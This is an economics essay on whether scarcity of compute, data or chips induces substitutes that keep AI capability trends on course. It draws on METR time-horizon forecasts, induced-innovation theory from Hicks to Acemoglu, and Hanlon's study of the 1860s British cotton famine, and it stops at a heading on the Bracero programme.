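# Induced innovation and AI forecasting: does scarcity of data, chips or power produce its own substitutes?

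## What the claim says and the terms it needs

Induced innovation is the hypothesis that when an input to production becomes scarce, inventors look for ways to use less of it. Economists have discussed it since 1932, mostly in relation to wages, farmland and energy. Many forecasters of AI progress rely on something like it, usually without using the name.

AI capability has risen along curves that look smooth. One of the best known comes from the research organisation METR and tracks the time horizon, which is the length of software task that an AI agent can complete with a 50% success rate. Length here means the time a skilled person needs for the task. From 2019 to 2025 the time horizon doubled about every seven months. *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns* (Whitfill, Snodin and Becker, 2025) starts from this trend. The curve rose because developers bought more computing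 power ("compute"), collected more data, found better algorithms and spent more money on all of it. Each of these is a driver of AI progress, meaning an input or activity whose growth raises capability.

When one driver of AI progress is about to run short, a forecaster has to consider two outcomes. That driver may become the binding constraint, which means that it limits progress and that more of everything else helps little. Or another driver may take its place, and the trend may continue unchanged.

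### Two forecasts from one history

A top-down forecast extends an aggregate trend, such as the time-horizon curve, to predict a date without modelling what drives the trend. A bottom-up forecast starts from the growth and limits of each driver and combines their effects. The two methods give similar dates as long as every driver keeps its old pace, because forecasters fit both to the same past. When a driver slows, the bottom-up forecast predicts slower progress, while the top-down forecast still extends the old trend.

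Whitfill and colleagues put a number on the difference. In their model the time horizon Y depends on training compute C multiplied by a factor A, which stands for the quality of the algorithms:

Y = F(A × C)

Algorithms improve at a rate that depends on E, the compute that researchers use for experiments:

dA/dt ∝ A^(1−β) × E^λ, with λ and β above zero

The exponent on A allows for ideas becoming harder to find as a field advances. Eventually, algorithms improve at λ/β times the growth rate of experimental compute. Time horizon and compute both grew at steady rates up to 2025. Given this, and if training and experiments take constant shares of total compute, the model implies that halving the growth rate of compute also halves the growth rate of the time horizon.

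Whitfill and colleagues then used OpenAI's own projection of its compute spending to 2030, in which growth slows from about 2028. AI agents reach month-long tasks at 50% reliability in 2033, compared with 2029 if the past trend continues. At 80% reliability the delay is seven years, because more of the progress has to happen during the slow period. The researchers describe the scenario as mainly illustrative, and its dates are now outdated, since METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (January 2026) put the doubling time since 2024 at 89 days. The gap between the two methods is more informative than either date. It arises because the model assumes that algorithms improve only as fast as experimental compute allows, so a shortage of compute also slows the one driver that might have replaced it. Whitfill and colleagues call that assumption contestable. It rules out what they term a software-only singularity,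 in which AI systems accelerate AI research without more hardware. A top-down forecaster who keeps to 2029 is therefore assuming that a substitute the model leaves out will prevent the four-year delay.

The record does not clearly favour either method. CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, argued some years ago that the growth of compute in deep learning could not last, because training was expensive, AI chips were in limited supply, and very large models caused congestion between processors. It thought the slowdown might already have begun. Yet Redwood Research's *What's going on with AI progress and trends?* (2025) put the growth of training compute at about 3.5-fold a year, with spending rising 2.6-fold and compute per dollar 1.35-fold. This does not quite refute CSET, which had denied only that the previous decade's rate could continue, but anyone who read it as a forecast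 of stagnation would have been badly wrong. Epoch AI's *Compute scaling will slow down due to increasing lead times* makes a newer case of the same type from a different limit. It argues that larger projects take longer to get from decision to product, and that investors who are unsure of their returns will prefer to invest in steps.

One argument for extending a trend line is that people's lists of its drivers are usually incomplete, so a trend that has continued after several of its causes faded may be a better guide than any account of the causes. Redwood Research describes one such change of causes under way in 2025. Extra compute seemed to improve models less than before in pretraining, the phase in which a model learns from a mass of text, and this was moving developers towards reinforcement learning, in which a model learns by trial and reward. Reinforcement learning is probably slower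 and harder to scale up, so the change might hold back compute growth for a time. Epoch AI's *What AI can currently do is not the story* calls extrapolation from past data "a well-tested approach for forecasting", but presents it as reliable mainly for tasks that AI systems already do with some minimal competence.

### Scarcity as the source of the next driver

A trend's past reliability alone is a weak reason to expect it to continue through a new kind of shortage. A top-down forecaster would need a mechanism to justify that expectation, and the obvious candidate is that scarcity itself produces the next driver of the trend.

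The British economist John Hicks gave the idea its classic form in 1932, in the chapter *Distribution and Economic Progress* of his book *The Theory of Wages*. He wrote that a change in the relative prices of inputs "is itself a spur to invention, and to invention of a particular kind", namely the kind that economises on whatever has become relatively expensive. This was his explanation for why most inventions seemed to save labour and so few saved capital (wireless was the standard example of one that did). Capital had tended to grow faster than labour, so labour had become relatively expensive and inventors had looked for ways to do without it. Hicks also considered whether people merely notice labour-saving machines more because they cause more social friction, or whether the science of the previous two centuries happened to favour machinery, but neither explanation seemed sufficient to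 him.

Hicks's claim is about the direction of invention. He did not say how quickly the inventions would come, or that they would fully offset the shortage. He also warned that his method compares two settled states of an economy, and that it would need large qualifications if used to compare two years quite close together. This warning is relevant to AI forecasts, which often cover periods of months.

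Ray Kurzweil, an inventor and futurist, made a much bolder claim for computing in *The Law of Accelerating Returns* (2001). He argued that when one method exhausts its potential, a new one takes over and exponential growth continues. He plotted the speed per $1,000 of 49 calculators and computers from across the twentieth century. Performance had grown exponentially through five successive technologies: the electromechanical calculators of the 1890 census, relays, vacuum tubes, transistors and integrated circuits. Moore's law, the regular doubling of the number of transistors on a chip, was only the latest stretch. He called each technology a "paradigm" and said it follows an S-curve, which starts slowly, steepens and flattens out.

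Kurzweil's essay says that one paradigm succeeds another, but his 2005 book, *The Singularity Is Near*, explains the mechanism more clearly. As a paradigm matures, he writes, "pressure begins to build for the next paradigm shift", and research money flows into creating it. In remarks published by the website Edge, Kurzweil says the pressure builds because people see the end of one paradigm coming and put more effort into the next.

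The equations in the 2001 essay do not support this claim. In their simplest version, computing power is proportional to knowledge of how to build computers, and knowledge grows in proportion to computing power, so both grow exponentially. Nothing in the equations runs out, so nothing has to be replaced. The remaining support is historical, and *Review of Kurzweil, The Singularity is Near*, posted on the forum LessWrong, objects that Kurzweil seems to have cherry-picked his examples and passed over the many technologies that broke his law. This objection is serious for a forecaster, because a list of technologies that had successors cannot show how often a technology runs out without one.

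### The three links

The claim that scarcity keeps a trend going is really a chain of three claims:

1. Scarcity redirects research.
2. The research yields a working substitute.
3. The substitute keeps the aggregate trend on its path.

Hicks's sentence covers only the redirection of research. Kurzweil's argument depends on every step in the chain, as does any forecast that relies on induced innovation to extend an AI trend past a known shortage.

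Research can change direction and still find nothing usable, because a high price reflects demand but doesn't change what physics or mathematics permits. Kurzweil's own forecast is an example. In 2001 he expected Moore's law to end by 2019 and three-dimensional circuits to succeed it, with carbon nanotubes among the candidates. He later reported a tremendous acceleration of research into molecular computing. That research did take place, but the processors that train AI models in 2026 are still made of silicon.

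A substitute that works may also come too late to keep a forecast on track. Suppose capability has been doubling every seven months and a forecast extends that trend, but progress stalls for three years until the substitute is ready. Capability would have doubled about five times in those three years, so it is now roughly a thirty-fifth of the forecast level. If growth resumes at its former speed, every later milestone will arrive three years behind the forecast, even though the substitute works. Progress would have to run faster than before for a while to catch up.

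The size of an invention's effect matters as well as its date. An invention that halves the compute needed for a given result has the same effect as one doubling of compute. If compute used to double every six months and has stopped growing, the invention makes up for six months of lost growth. Sustaining the earlier trend takes a series of such inventions, and a single success is weak evidence that more will follow.

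### Three responses to scarcity

Users of a scarce input can respond in several ways, and forecasters often count all of them as innovation. In a farming region that runs short of water, farmers can drill deeper wells, which produces more of the input. They can also install drip irrigation, which is already on sale but did not pay while water was cheap. Or a plant breeder can develop a crop that needs less water, which is the only one of the three responses that is induced innovation.

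Hicks drew part of this distinction when he listed three forms of substitution: a shift towards goods that need less of the expensive input, the adoption of known methods that were previously unprofitable, and a search for new methods. Deeper wells are not on his list because they relieve the shortage without substituting anything for the scarce input.

A forecaster should distinguish the three responses because they behave differently over time. New supply takes as long as construction takes, which one can often estimate from permits and order books. A switch to a known technique can be quick, but it yields only a single gain. Once every farm has drip irrigation, for example, adopting it can't save any more water in the next drought. Invention can in principle keep producing gains, but its timing can't be reliably predicted. With any of the three, the statistics can show that output kept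 growing while an input became scarce, so that growth alone isn't evidence that scarcity produced an invention.

### Market prices and shadow prices

Hicks wrote about prices, but some scarce inputs have no price that reflects their scarcity. The quantity that matters is the scarcity price, which is what one more unit of an input is worth to its users. When anyone can buy the input, its scarcity price appears as a market price. If a drought empties the reservoirs behind a country's hydroelectric dams and the wholesale price of electricity triples, every factory can see the scarcity in its bill, and an engineer elsewhere with an idea for a more efficient motor can see it in the market price.

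Rationing, delays and bans can keep an input's scarcity from showing in its market price. Suppose a government allows a firm to import only 100 machines at $1,000 each, and one more machine would bring in $5,000 before subtracting its purchase price. The firm still pays $1,000 per machine, but the extra machine would be worth $5,000 to it. That $5,000 is the machine's shadow price, the value of one more unit of an input whose market price does not show its scarcity. Under a complete ban, the machine has a shadow price even though the firm cannot buy any. The shortage gives the firm a strong reason to look for a way round it, while foreign firms that can buy freely have no new reason to do so. Shadow prices have to be inferred from waiting lists, smugglers' premiums or the profits that firms forgo, so it is easy to assert one that is difficult to check.

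### The timing test

A detail in Kurzweil's account of the vacuum tube counts against the strong form of his claim. He notes that by about 1960, when engineers could shrink tubes no further, transistors already had a strong market in portable radios. Growth continued because computer makers could adopt a known device that was already on sale. The limits of the tube explain why computers changed over when they did, but reaching those limits around 1960 cannot explain the existence of a device that was already in radios.

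We can therefore test any supposed case of induced innovation in AI by checking whether work on the substitute began before or after the scarcity appeared. If it began afterwards, the case fits the hypothesis, though researchers may have had other reasons for starting when they did. If it began before, scarcity may have sped up the substitute's adoption or refinement, but it didn't prompt the original idea.

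On Kurzweil's account, people respond to shortages they see coming, so a shortage can prompt work that begins before it arrives. Deciding whether it did requires knowing when researchers came to expect the shortage, when it arrived, and what reasons they gave for the work at the time. If someone developed a technique years before anyone expected a shortage, the shortage did not prompt it.

A technique that already works in some niche can reach full use much sooner than one that nobody has thought of, and a trend is more likely to hold if the wait for a substitute is short. But scarcity did not produce that technique, and forecasters have no general reason to expect one for the next input that runs out. A forecaster who relies on ready substitutes has to check which ones exist for each input and how developed they are, which makes the forecast a bottom-up one.

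## What economic theory predicts when an input becomes scarce

Hicks claimed that when an input becomes expensive, inventors look for ways to use less of it. W. E. G. Salter objected in *Productivity and Technical Change* (1960) that an entrepreneur is "interested in reducing costs in total, not particular costs", and should welcome any advance that lowers the total. A dollar saved on machinery is worth as much to a firm as a dollar saved on wages, so a rise in wages gives it no obvious reason to look for labour-saving inventions in particular. According to the economic historian Nathan Rosenberg in *The Direction of Technological Change* (1969), this had become the standard view among theorists by the end of the decade.

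Salter's objection still allows for ordinary substitution, in which firms respond to higher wages by switching to machines already on sale. Once they have switched, the last dollar spent on labour adds as much to output as the last dollar spent on machinery, so neither input is more expensive relative to what it adds. Salter argued that firms then have no reason to favour new methods that save labour over those that save machinery.

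### Cost shares and Kennedy's frontier

One reply is that firms spend more on some inputs than on others. Suppose a bakery spends 80% of its budget on wages and 20% on ovens and fuel. If its workers become 1% more productive, its total costs fall by about 0.8%, while a 1% improvement in how productively it uses ovens and fuel saves only about 0.2%. If both improvements are equally hard to find, the bakery should look for ways to make its workers more productive, even though it cares only about total costs.

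The economist Charles Kennedy built a theory on this idea in 1964, and Acemoglu (2001), in *Factor Prices and Technical Change*, sets out a version of it. Let Z be the input that will become scarce and L the other input. Output is

Y = F(N_Z × Z, N_L × L)

where N_Z and N_L measure the quality of the technology for each input. Doubling N_Z lets one unit of Z do the work of two. The firm chooses how fast to improve each technology, and it wants its costs to fall as quickly as possible. If s is the share of Z in total costs, and g_Z and g_L are the growth rates of the two technologies, costs fall at the rate

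R = s × g_Z + (1 − s) × g_L

Kennedy's innovation possibility frontier is the set of best combinations of g_Z and g_L that research can achieve. Faster improvement in one technology means slower improvement in the other, and the trade-off gets steeper the further the firm goes in either direction. For example, suppose the squares of the two growth rates, in per cent a year, must add up to 25. If Z makes up 20% of costs, the firm does best with g_Z at about 1.2% and g_L at about 4.9%. If Z's share rises to 50%, the firm does best with about 3.5% for each. The firm therefore shifts research towards the input whose share of costs has risen.

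A shortage raises an input's price but reduces the quantity used, so the input's share of costs can rise or fall. Which happens depends on the elasticity of substitution, σ, the percentage by which firms cut their use of one input relative to the other when its relative price rises by 1%. Suppose the supply of Z halves while L stays the same. If σ is 0.5, the relative price of Z quadruples and spending on Z relative to L doubles. If σ is 2, the relative price rises only 1.41 times and relative spending on Z falls to 0.71 of its old level. So in Kennedy's theory, a shortage draws research towards the scarce input only if σ is below 1, meaning that the two inputs are hard to substitute for each other.

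The theory also offered an explanation for Hicks's observation that most inventions save labour. People can accumulate capital by saving, but in the model the supply of labour is fixed, so only research can get more out of it. Emmanuel Drandakis and Edmund Phelps showed in 1965 that, if σ is below 1, the economy settles into a state where all technical progress raises the productivity of labour and wages' share of income stays constant.

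The theory's weakness was in its assumptions. Kennedy assumed that the frontier existed and that firms moved along it to cut costs as fast as possible at each moment. Nobody in the theory pays for research, and nothing explains the frontier's shape. Paul Samuelson criticised the approach in 1965 and William Nordhaus did so in 1973. Acemoglu (2014), in *Localized and Biased Technologies*, agrees with them that the goal it assigns to firms is hard to justify. Economists would normally assume that a firm maximises its profits over time, but in this model those profits have no finite maximum if prices stay the same. Doubling both inputs doubles a firm's output, and doubling both technologies as well quadruples it, so the firm would want to grow without limit. Economists in the 1960s did not yet have the tools to solve this problem.

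### Bottlenecks as focusing devices

Rosenberg answered Salter without using a frontier. He agreed that firms always want to cut costs, but thought this explained little, because a constant motive cannot explain why engineers worked on a particular problem in a particular decade. Firms cannot search in every direction at once, so most start from the process they already run and work on whatever restricts it most. Rosenberg called the things that direct their attention in this way "focusing devices."

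Some of his examples are bottlenecks within a technology. At the Paris Exposition of 1900, Frederick Taylor and his associates showed a new steel for cutting tools, which could take heavy cuts in hard metal at 80 to 100 feet a minute, up from a maximum of about 22. Existing machine tools could not withstand the strain, so manufacturers redesigned their frames, drives and controls. In other examples the constraint was a strike. William Fairbairn developed a riveting machine when boilermakers at his Manchester factory stopped work, and he patented it in 1837. With the machine, two men and a boy could fix as many rivets in an hour as three men and a boy had fixed in a twelve-hour day.

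Market prices played no part in some of Rosenberg's cases. James Watt needed to turn the back-and-forth motion of his steam engine into rotation. A crank was the obvious way, but he feared that another inventor's patent covered it, so he invented a different gear. In the 1840s the Admiralty restricted the size and shape of a railway bridge over the Menai Strait in Wales, and the engineers developed a new method of construction. What they learned about the strength of iron was soon useful for cranes, ships and buildings. The forbidden option still had a shadow price, since Watt would presumably have paid something to use a crank without risk. Rosenberg's account therefore extends to rationed and banned inputs, where a theory based on cost shares is of little use.

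It is weaker as a guide to what will happen next. Rosenberg wrote that historical examples prove nothing on their own, and he defended only the proposition that "new constraints have sometimes proven beneficial". Nearly all of his cases are successes. One exception, in a footnote, is the contest between armour and firearms. Sixteenth-century armourers knew they needed to stop bullets and had every reason to try, but the armour that did so was intolerably heavy. A suit made for the Duke of Guise in 1588 weighed more than 100 pounds without its leg pieces, and by the mid-seventeenth century infantry commonly wore nothing stronger than a leather jerkin.

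Some of the successes also look less impressive because the invention came before the shortage. Rosenberg credits the British blockade in the First World War with leading German chemists to perfect a process for fixing nitrogen from the air, which replaced nitrates imported from Chile. But the chemical company BASF had already opened a plant using such a process in 1913. The blockade gave Germany a strong reason to expand and improve a process that already existed.

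### The price effect and the market-size effect

By about 1990 economists had models in which the inventor of a machine earns a monopoly profit from selling it. This solved the problem of the firm that wants to grow without limit, because the people who choose the technology are no longer the people who use it. Acemoglu (2002), in *Directed Technical Change*, used such a model to work out which input the inventors will design machines for, and found two opposing effects.

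If a farming region's water supply halves, irrigated crops become scarcer and more expensive, so farmers will pay more for equipment that helps to grow them. This price effect favours invention for the scarce input. But there is also half as much water to distribute, so manufacturers sell less irrigation equipment. This market-size effect favours invention for the abundant input. Hicks and the theorists of the 1960s concentrated on prices and did not identify the market-size effect.

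In the model, one good is made with Z and machines designed for Z, and another is made with L and machines designed for L. Let π_Z and π_L be the profit from a machine of each type, and p_Z and p_L the prices of the two goods. The ratio of profits is

π_Z / π_L = (p_Z / p_L)^(1/β) × (Z / L)

where β is a number between 0 and 1 that describes how much each input contributes to its good. The first factor on the right is the price effect and the second is the market-size effect.

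The prices themselves depend on how much of each good the economy can produce, which in turn depends on the inputs and their technologies. When one works this out, the price term is proportional to (N_Z × Z / (N_L × L))^(−1/σ). Substituting it into the first equation gives

π_Z / π_L ∝ (N_Z / N_L)^(−1/σ) × (Z / L)^((σ−1)/σ)

Suppose Z halves while technology stays fixed. If σ is 0.5, machines for Z become twice as profitable relative to machines for L, because the price effect is stronger than the market-size effect. If σ is 2, their relative profit falls to 0.71 of its old level, because the market-size effect is stronger. The two effects cancel when σ is exactly 1. Relative spending in Kennedy's theory changes by the same factors, so the newer model leads to the same conclusion about the direction of innovation, and it also explains who does the research and what they earn from it.

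The last step is to find out how far research shifts before it settles. That depends on a parameter, δ, which measures how much research on one technology builds on its own past. If δ is 0, research on each technology draws equally on existing knowledge of both. If δ is 1, it draws only on knowledge of its own technology. Researchers move between the two fields until they earn the same in each, which requires

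(N_Z / N_L)^δ × (π_Z / π_L) = constant

Combining this with the previous equation gives the long-run result:

N_Z / N_L ∝ (Z / L)^((σ−1)/(1−δσ))

It holds as long as δσ is below 1. Above 1, a lead in one technology makes further research on it increasingly attractive, and the system doesn't settle.

### An input that halves

The formula shows how much of a shortage research can make up for. The shortage and the research response both change the effective relative supply of Z, which is N_Z × Z divided by N_L × L. If Z halves and its relative technology, N_Z/N_L, doubles, the effective relative supply returns to its original level. The table gives the long-run result for four cases, with every quantity set to 1 before the shortage.

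| σ | δ | Relative technology for Z | Effective relative supply of Z | Relative price of Z before research responds | Relative price of Z afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0 | 1.41 | 0.71 | 4.00 | 2.83 |
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 1.59 | 0.79 | 4.00 | 2.52 |
| 0.5 | 1 | 2.00 | 1.00 | 4.00 | 2.00 |
| 2 | 0 | 0.50 | 0.25 | 1.41 | 1.00 |

When σ is 0.5 and δ is 0, research shifts towards the scarce input but leaves much of the shortage in place. A higher δ brings the offset closer to complete, because early progress on the scarce input makes later progress easier. For any σ below 1, the offset is complete only when δ is 1, and the model never produces more than a full offset.

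When σ is 2, the technology for the scarce input falls to half its old level relative to the other technology. Firms may still cope with the shortage, because inventors improve the abundant input and firms can easily use it in place of the scarce one. For instance, if gas runs short, a power company that can burn either gas or coal may gain more from better coal boilers than from better gas turbines.

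The price columns show that research brings the relative price of Z down from its initial peak whether σ is above or below 1, because the new technology reduces the demand for Z relative to L. In this limited sense, Hicks was right about direction. When σ is 2, the relative price returns to its original level although Z is still half as plentiful as before. So a price that has fallen back to normal does not show that inventors have found a way to get more out of the scarce input.

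### Direction and pace

All of these results are about the ratio of two technologies, N_Z / N_L. That ratio can rise by a factor of 1.41 because research on Z speeds up, research on L slows down, or both. If the number of researchers is fixed, everyone who starts working on the scarce input stops working on something else. Even a complete offset (δ = 1) restores only the balance between the inputs. The economy still has less of Z, and the researchers who restored the balance would otherwise have made other improvements.

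The formula also doesn't show how long the adjustment takes, because it compares one long-run balance with another, as Hicks's method did. If the technology for Z improves two percentage points a year faster than the technology for L, a relative gain of 1.41 takes about 17 years. If the difference is 20 points, it takes less than two years. The formula is consistent with both, but only the faster adjustment would give much support to a forecast that AI progress will stay on a trend that doubles every few months.

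A forecaster would also need to know σ for the inputs in question. Researchers have estimated it for compute and research staff in AI, but their results disagree, as a later section explains.

### The Habakkuk thesis

A claim about the pace of progress needs a different argument. The best-known historical example is the Habakkuk thesis, which the British economic historian H. J. Habakkuk put forward in 1962. He argued that technology advanced faster in the United States than in Britain in the nineteenth century because American labour was scarce. Land was cheap and fertile, so people could earn a good living from farming, and factory owners had to pay high wages to attract workers. This gave American owners a stronger reason than their British competitors had to replace workers with machines.

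Acemoglu (2010), in *When Does Labor Scarcity Encourage Innovation?*, looked for the conditions under which it does. Scarce labour raises wages, which makes a labour-saving machine worth more per worker, but it also leaves fewer workers to use new machines and lower profits to pay for them. In most standard models of economic growth, a shortage of labour slows the introduction of new technology.

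His answer depends on the marginal product of the scarce input, which is the extra output from one more unit of it. Scarcity encourages technological advances if they lower this marginal product and discourages them if they raise it.

The proof is short if a single firm supplies one technology. Let θ be the level of that technology and C(θ) the cost of developing it. Let G(Z, θ) be users' output with that technology, an amount Z of the scarce input, and fixed amounts of everything else. In suitable units, the supplier's profit is G(Z, θ) − C(θ).

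1. The supplier keeps improving the technology until the next improvement would bring in only as much as it costs:

∂G/∂θ = dC/dθ

2. This equation must still hold after a small change in Z. Differentiating both sides with respect to Z and rearranging gives

dθ/dZ = (∂²G/∂θ∂Z) / (d²C/dθ² − ∂²G/∂θ²)

3. The denominator is positive, because each further improvement costs more than the last and adds no more than the last. The sign of dθ/dZ is therefore the sign of the numerator.

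4. The numerator is the effect of better technology on the marginal product of Z. If it is negative, θ rises when Z falls, so scarcity encourages the advance. If it is positive, θ falls along with Z.

The separation between supplier and users matters because a competitive firm that chooses its own technology has already improved it to the point where a little more improvement would add to output exactly what it costs. A shortage may lead the firm to choose a different technology, but a small change brings no net gain. Acemoglu applies this to Habakkuk's comparison of American and British manufacturers. If both simply chose the methods that suited their own wages, the American machines were not more advanced in any useful sense. They would have reduced net output in Britain, or British manufacturers would have installed them too.

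A monopoly supplier receives only part of the value of each improvement to its technology, so it improves the technology less than would be best for the whole economy. If scarcity leads it to go further, the economy gains from the improvement. The same is true when firms learn from one another's technology without paying for it. But the gain may be smaller than the loss from having less of the input. Acemoglu notes that in the similar case of wages forced above their market level, total output rises only if technology improves enough, and may otherwise fall.

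According to the theorem, Habakkuk's argument works only if the new machines lowered the marginal product of labour. This is plausible for machines that take over tasks workers used to do. Acemoglu cites the historian Robert Allen, who argues that the spinning machines of eighteenth-century Britain spread slowly in France and India because wages there were too low to make them worthwhile. But wages have risen enormously over the long run, which suggests that technology on the whole has raised the marginal product of labour. Acemoglu replies that both can be true, since past inventions may have raised wages even if the next machine a firm considers would reduce its need for workers.

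Habakkuk's account of the American economy also has problems. Before the Civil War, capital was scarce as well as labour and interest rates were high, so manufacturers could save on expensive workers only by using expensive machines. The economic historian Peter Temin also disputed the thesis's assumptions about land and agriculture. More direct evidence has to come from cases where researchers can date a shortage and count the inventions that followed, such as British mills' loss of American cotton in the 1860s.

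### Two kinds of chip-saving method

The theorem predicts that a chip shortage will discourage a method that makes each extra chip more valuable, even if the method gets the same result from fewer chips. This conflicts with how people often describe chip-saving methods, which is as a natural response to a shortage.

Suppose one chip can transcribe 10 hours of audio a day and a new method doubles this to 20. A company has a contract for 1,000 hours a day and no other use for its chips. With 80 chips, it can transcribe only 800 hours, and the method would let it complete the other 200. With 120 chips, it can already fulfil the contract, so the method is worth nothing to it. A shortage of chips therefore makes the company more willing to pay for the method, and once it has the method, it gains nothing from an extra chip.

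Another company can sell all the transcription it produces at a fixed price. The new method raises each chip's output from 10 hours of audio a day to 20, so it gives the company another 800 hours a day to sell if it has 80 chips, and another 1,200 if it has 120. A chip shortage makes the method less valuable to this company, because it has fewer chips to use it on. The method halves the chips needed per hour of audio for both companies, but a shortage has opposite effects on what they would pay for it.

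Most real cases fall between the two, because a shortage that affects every company also pushes up the price of what they sell. If output depends on chips and one other input, with constant returns to scale and a constant σ, the effect depends on s, the share of chips in total costs. A method that makes every chip more productive lowers the marginal product of chips if σ is less than 1 − s, and raises it if σ is greater. With σ at 0.5, a shortage encourages research into the method if chips make up 30% of costs, but discourages it if they make up 60%. When σ is below 1, a worsening shortage also raises the share of chips in costs, so it can encourage such research at first and discourage it later.

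This affects the model of Whitfill and colleagues, in which capability depends on training compute multiplied by the quality of algorithms. If both factors and the time horizon grow at steady rates, the time horizon is a power of that product. A developer whose revenue rose in proportion to the time horizon would then resemble the company that can sell everything it produces. Better algorithms would make each extra chip more valuable to it, and a shortage of chips would give it less reason to improve its algorithms. A developer whose customers need only a fixed amount of work at a fixed level of quality would have more reason to improve its algorithms when chips are scarce.

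AI developers also write many of their own algorithms, so they resemble the firm that chooses its own technology. A developer short of chips may switch to methods that a better-supplied competitor has already considered and rejected. The switch helps the developer cope with its shortage, but it advances the field only if other developers can learn something useful from it, for instance through published papers or staff who change employers.

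## Cotton in the 1860s and farm workers in the 1960s

In April 1861, at the start of the American Civil War, the Union Navy began to blockade the ports of the Southern states, which had supplied 77% of Britain's raw cotton the year before. Britain could not grow its own, and cotton textiles were its largest manufacturing industry and its largest export. Hanlon (2015), in *Necessity Is the Mother of Invention*, used the blockade to study how a sudden loss of supply affects what people invent.

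India, the only other large supplier, provided 17% of British cotton imports in 1860 and 74% in 1862, according to Hanlon's 2014 manuscript of the paper. British mills disliked Indian cotton. Its seeds were small and clung to the fibre, and the churka, the hand-operated machine that Indian growers used, often failed to remove them. American saw gins removed the seeds but cut the fibres short. Middlemen added dirt and salt water to make the cotton heavier, and exporters pressed it so tightly for the long voyage that mills had trouble opening the bales.

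### Which machines inventors worked on

Three kinds of machine dealt with these problems. Gins separated the seeds from the fibre, openers and scutchers loosened the cotton and beat out the dirt, and some carding machines had parts that removed the remaining dirt. Hanlon counted British patents for these machines from 1855 to 1876 and compared them with patents for 19 other kinds of machinery for preparing and spinning fibre.

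Before the war, machines for Indian cotton accounted for 4–6% of the patents in this group. Their share rose above 15% during the war, peaked in 1863 and was back to 6% by 1867. The number of patents for these machines roughly tripled relative to the other kinds of machinery. This increase is just barely statistically significant on the strictest of Hanlon's tests. Patents that their owners later paid to renew, presumably the more valuable ones, also increased, but that increase is not statistically significant on the strictest test.

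Inventors responded faster for some machines than for others. Patents for carding machines rose first, those for openers and scutchers peaked in 1862–63, and those for gins peaked in 1863–64. Many of the carding patents covered parts that a mill could add to a machine it already owned. Dobson & Barlow, a large machine maker in Bolton, took orders during the war to alter at least 1,085 carding machines. A gin was often an entirely new machine, and British engineers had little experience of making them. Dobson & Barlow's order books list no gins before the war, but the firm then sold four designs in four years.

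The first patents came too soon to be new ideas. Hanlon's earlier draft, *Necessity is the Mother of Invention* (2013), attributes the initial jump almost entirely to people patenting ideas they already had, which the war had suddenly made valuable. One of the four Dobson & Barlow designs, the Macarthy gin, shared its name with a roller gin patented in the United States in 1840. The peak in gin patents two to three years into the war is better evidence of new invention, since inventors of earlier gins had typically taken one to three years to develop a design. Hanlon also argues that if the most valuable inventions had existed before 1861, their inventors would probably have patented them then, but this argument is weaker because a machine for Indian cotton was worth much less before the war.

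### Invention for the abundant fibre

Hanlon found little sign of inventions that got more yarn out of each pound of American cotton, the fibre that had become scarce, although a simple reading of Hicks would predict them. Combing machines, which remove short fibres, were a major source of waste, yet patents for them did not increase (mills may simply have combed less). Data on the weight of cotton lost in production give a similar result. Hanlon estimates that mills wasted 9.6% of their non-Indian cotton, most of it American, at the start of the war, and about 10% in 1866–68. For Indian cotton, the estimate fell from 22% in 1862 to between 15.5% and 17.9% in 1866–68.

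Hanlon's paper shows that scarcity redirected research, and Bellemare (2015) welcomed it as showing that the induced innovation hypothesis holds in practice. But the research went to Indian cotton, which had become relatively abundant. The theory of directed technical change predicts this when the elasticity of substitution between inputs (σ) is above 1, which is plausible here because American and Indian cotton could both go into cheap cloth.

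Prices provide a second test. Indian cotton became much more abundant relative to American cotton, so its relative price should have fallen, even though both kinds were expensive during the war. It did at first, reaching its lowest point in two decades of data by early 1862. But it began to recover in October 1862, and from 1863 until 1874 it was at or above its pre-war level. In Hanlon's version of the model, which sets δ at 0, such a recovery requires a σ of at least 2.

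Brazilian and Egyptian cotton make the recovery look less like a coincidence. Both also became more abundant relative to American cotton, but the quantities were too small for inventors to put much effort into them, and their relative prices mostly stayed low. Hanlon also compares 1866 with 1858, when a rebellion in India had disrupted supply. Britain received 361,000 bales of Indian cotton in 1858 and about 1.87 million in 1866, yet the relative price was similar in both years.

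The timing fits less well, because the price began to recover about a year before gin patents peaked. Hanlon replies that many carding and opening machines already had patents by then, and that merchants could store cotton for up to a year in expectation of better machines. This is possible, but expectations would then have to explain part of the recovery. Mills may also have learned to handle Indian cotton by using it, and Hanlon considers learning by doing a serious alternative to the theory.

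No one knows σ well enough to say that the theory passed a strict test. The economist Douglas Irwin put it at 1.96 in 2003. Hanlon's estimates are above 5.5, but they rest on few observations, and he considers the available estimates too imprecise for such a test. The evidence is therefore consistent with a σ of about 2 or more, but much of the support for such a value is that it would explain the prices.

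A forecaster also has to decide which two inputs σ refers to. It was probably above 1 between American and Indian cotton. It must have been very low between cotton of any kind and a mill's other inputs, such as labour and machinery, because extra workers cannot make yarn without fibre. For that second pair, the theory predicts research into saving fibre, but there was little to save. Mills already turned about 90% of the weight of American cotton into yarn, so even a process with no waste would have produced only about 11% more yarn per pound.

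### The mills' output during the war

Despite the new machines, the industry's output fell by as much as half. Hundreds of thousands of mill workers lost their jobs or worked short hours during the Lancashire Cotton Famine. India, Brazil and Egypt exported more, but they could not expand quickly enough to replace the American supply. Mills also wasted less cotton, but the saving was small compared with the shortage. Hanlon estimates that mills in 1866–68 got 5–8% more yarn from a pound of Indian cotton than in 1862. This estimate excludes any gain from faster ginning in India, but that gain would have had to be enormous to make up the difference.

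Economic historians disagree about how much of the loss to blame on the blockade. Eugene Brady argued in 1963 that the mills cut production because they had made too much cloth in 1860–61, noting that stocks of raw cotton remained high relative to imports. Hanlon answers that imports had collapsed and mills were running down their stocks, so the high ratio does not mean that cotton was plentiful. Hanlon seems right, particularly since the price of every kind of cotton rose sharply, though a glut of cloth may have worsened the early part of the slump.

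Production recovered almost immediately after the war, even though imports of American cotton remained low until 1870. Indian cotton and the machines for it must therefore have contributed, but they arrived too late and on too small a scale to keep output on its earlier path during the four years of war. Hanlon (2014), in *Temporary Shocks and Persistent Effects in the Urban System*, finds that employment in the affected cities also grew more slowly in the long run. About half of the slowdown was in industries other than cotton textiles, mainly because the shock spread to suppliers such as makers of machinery and metal goods.

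### The end of the Bracero programme

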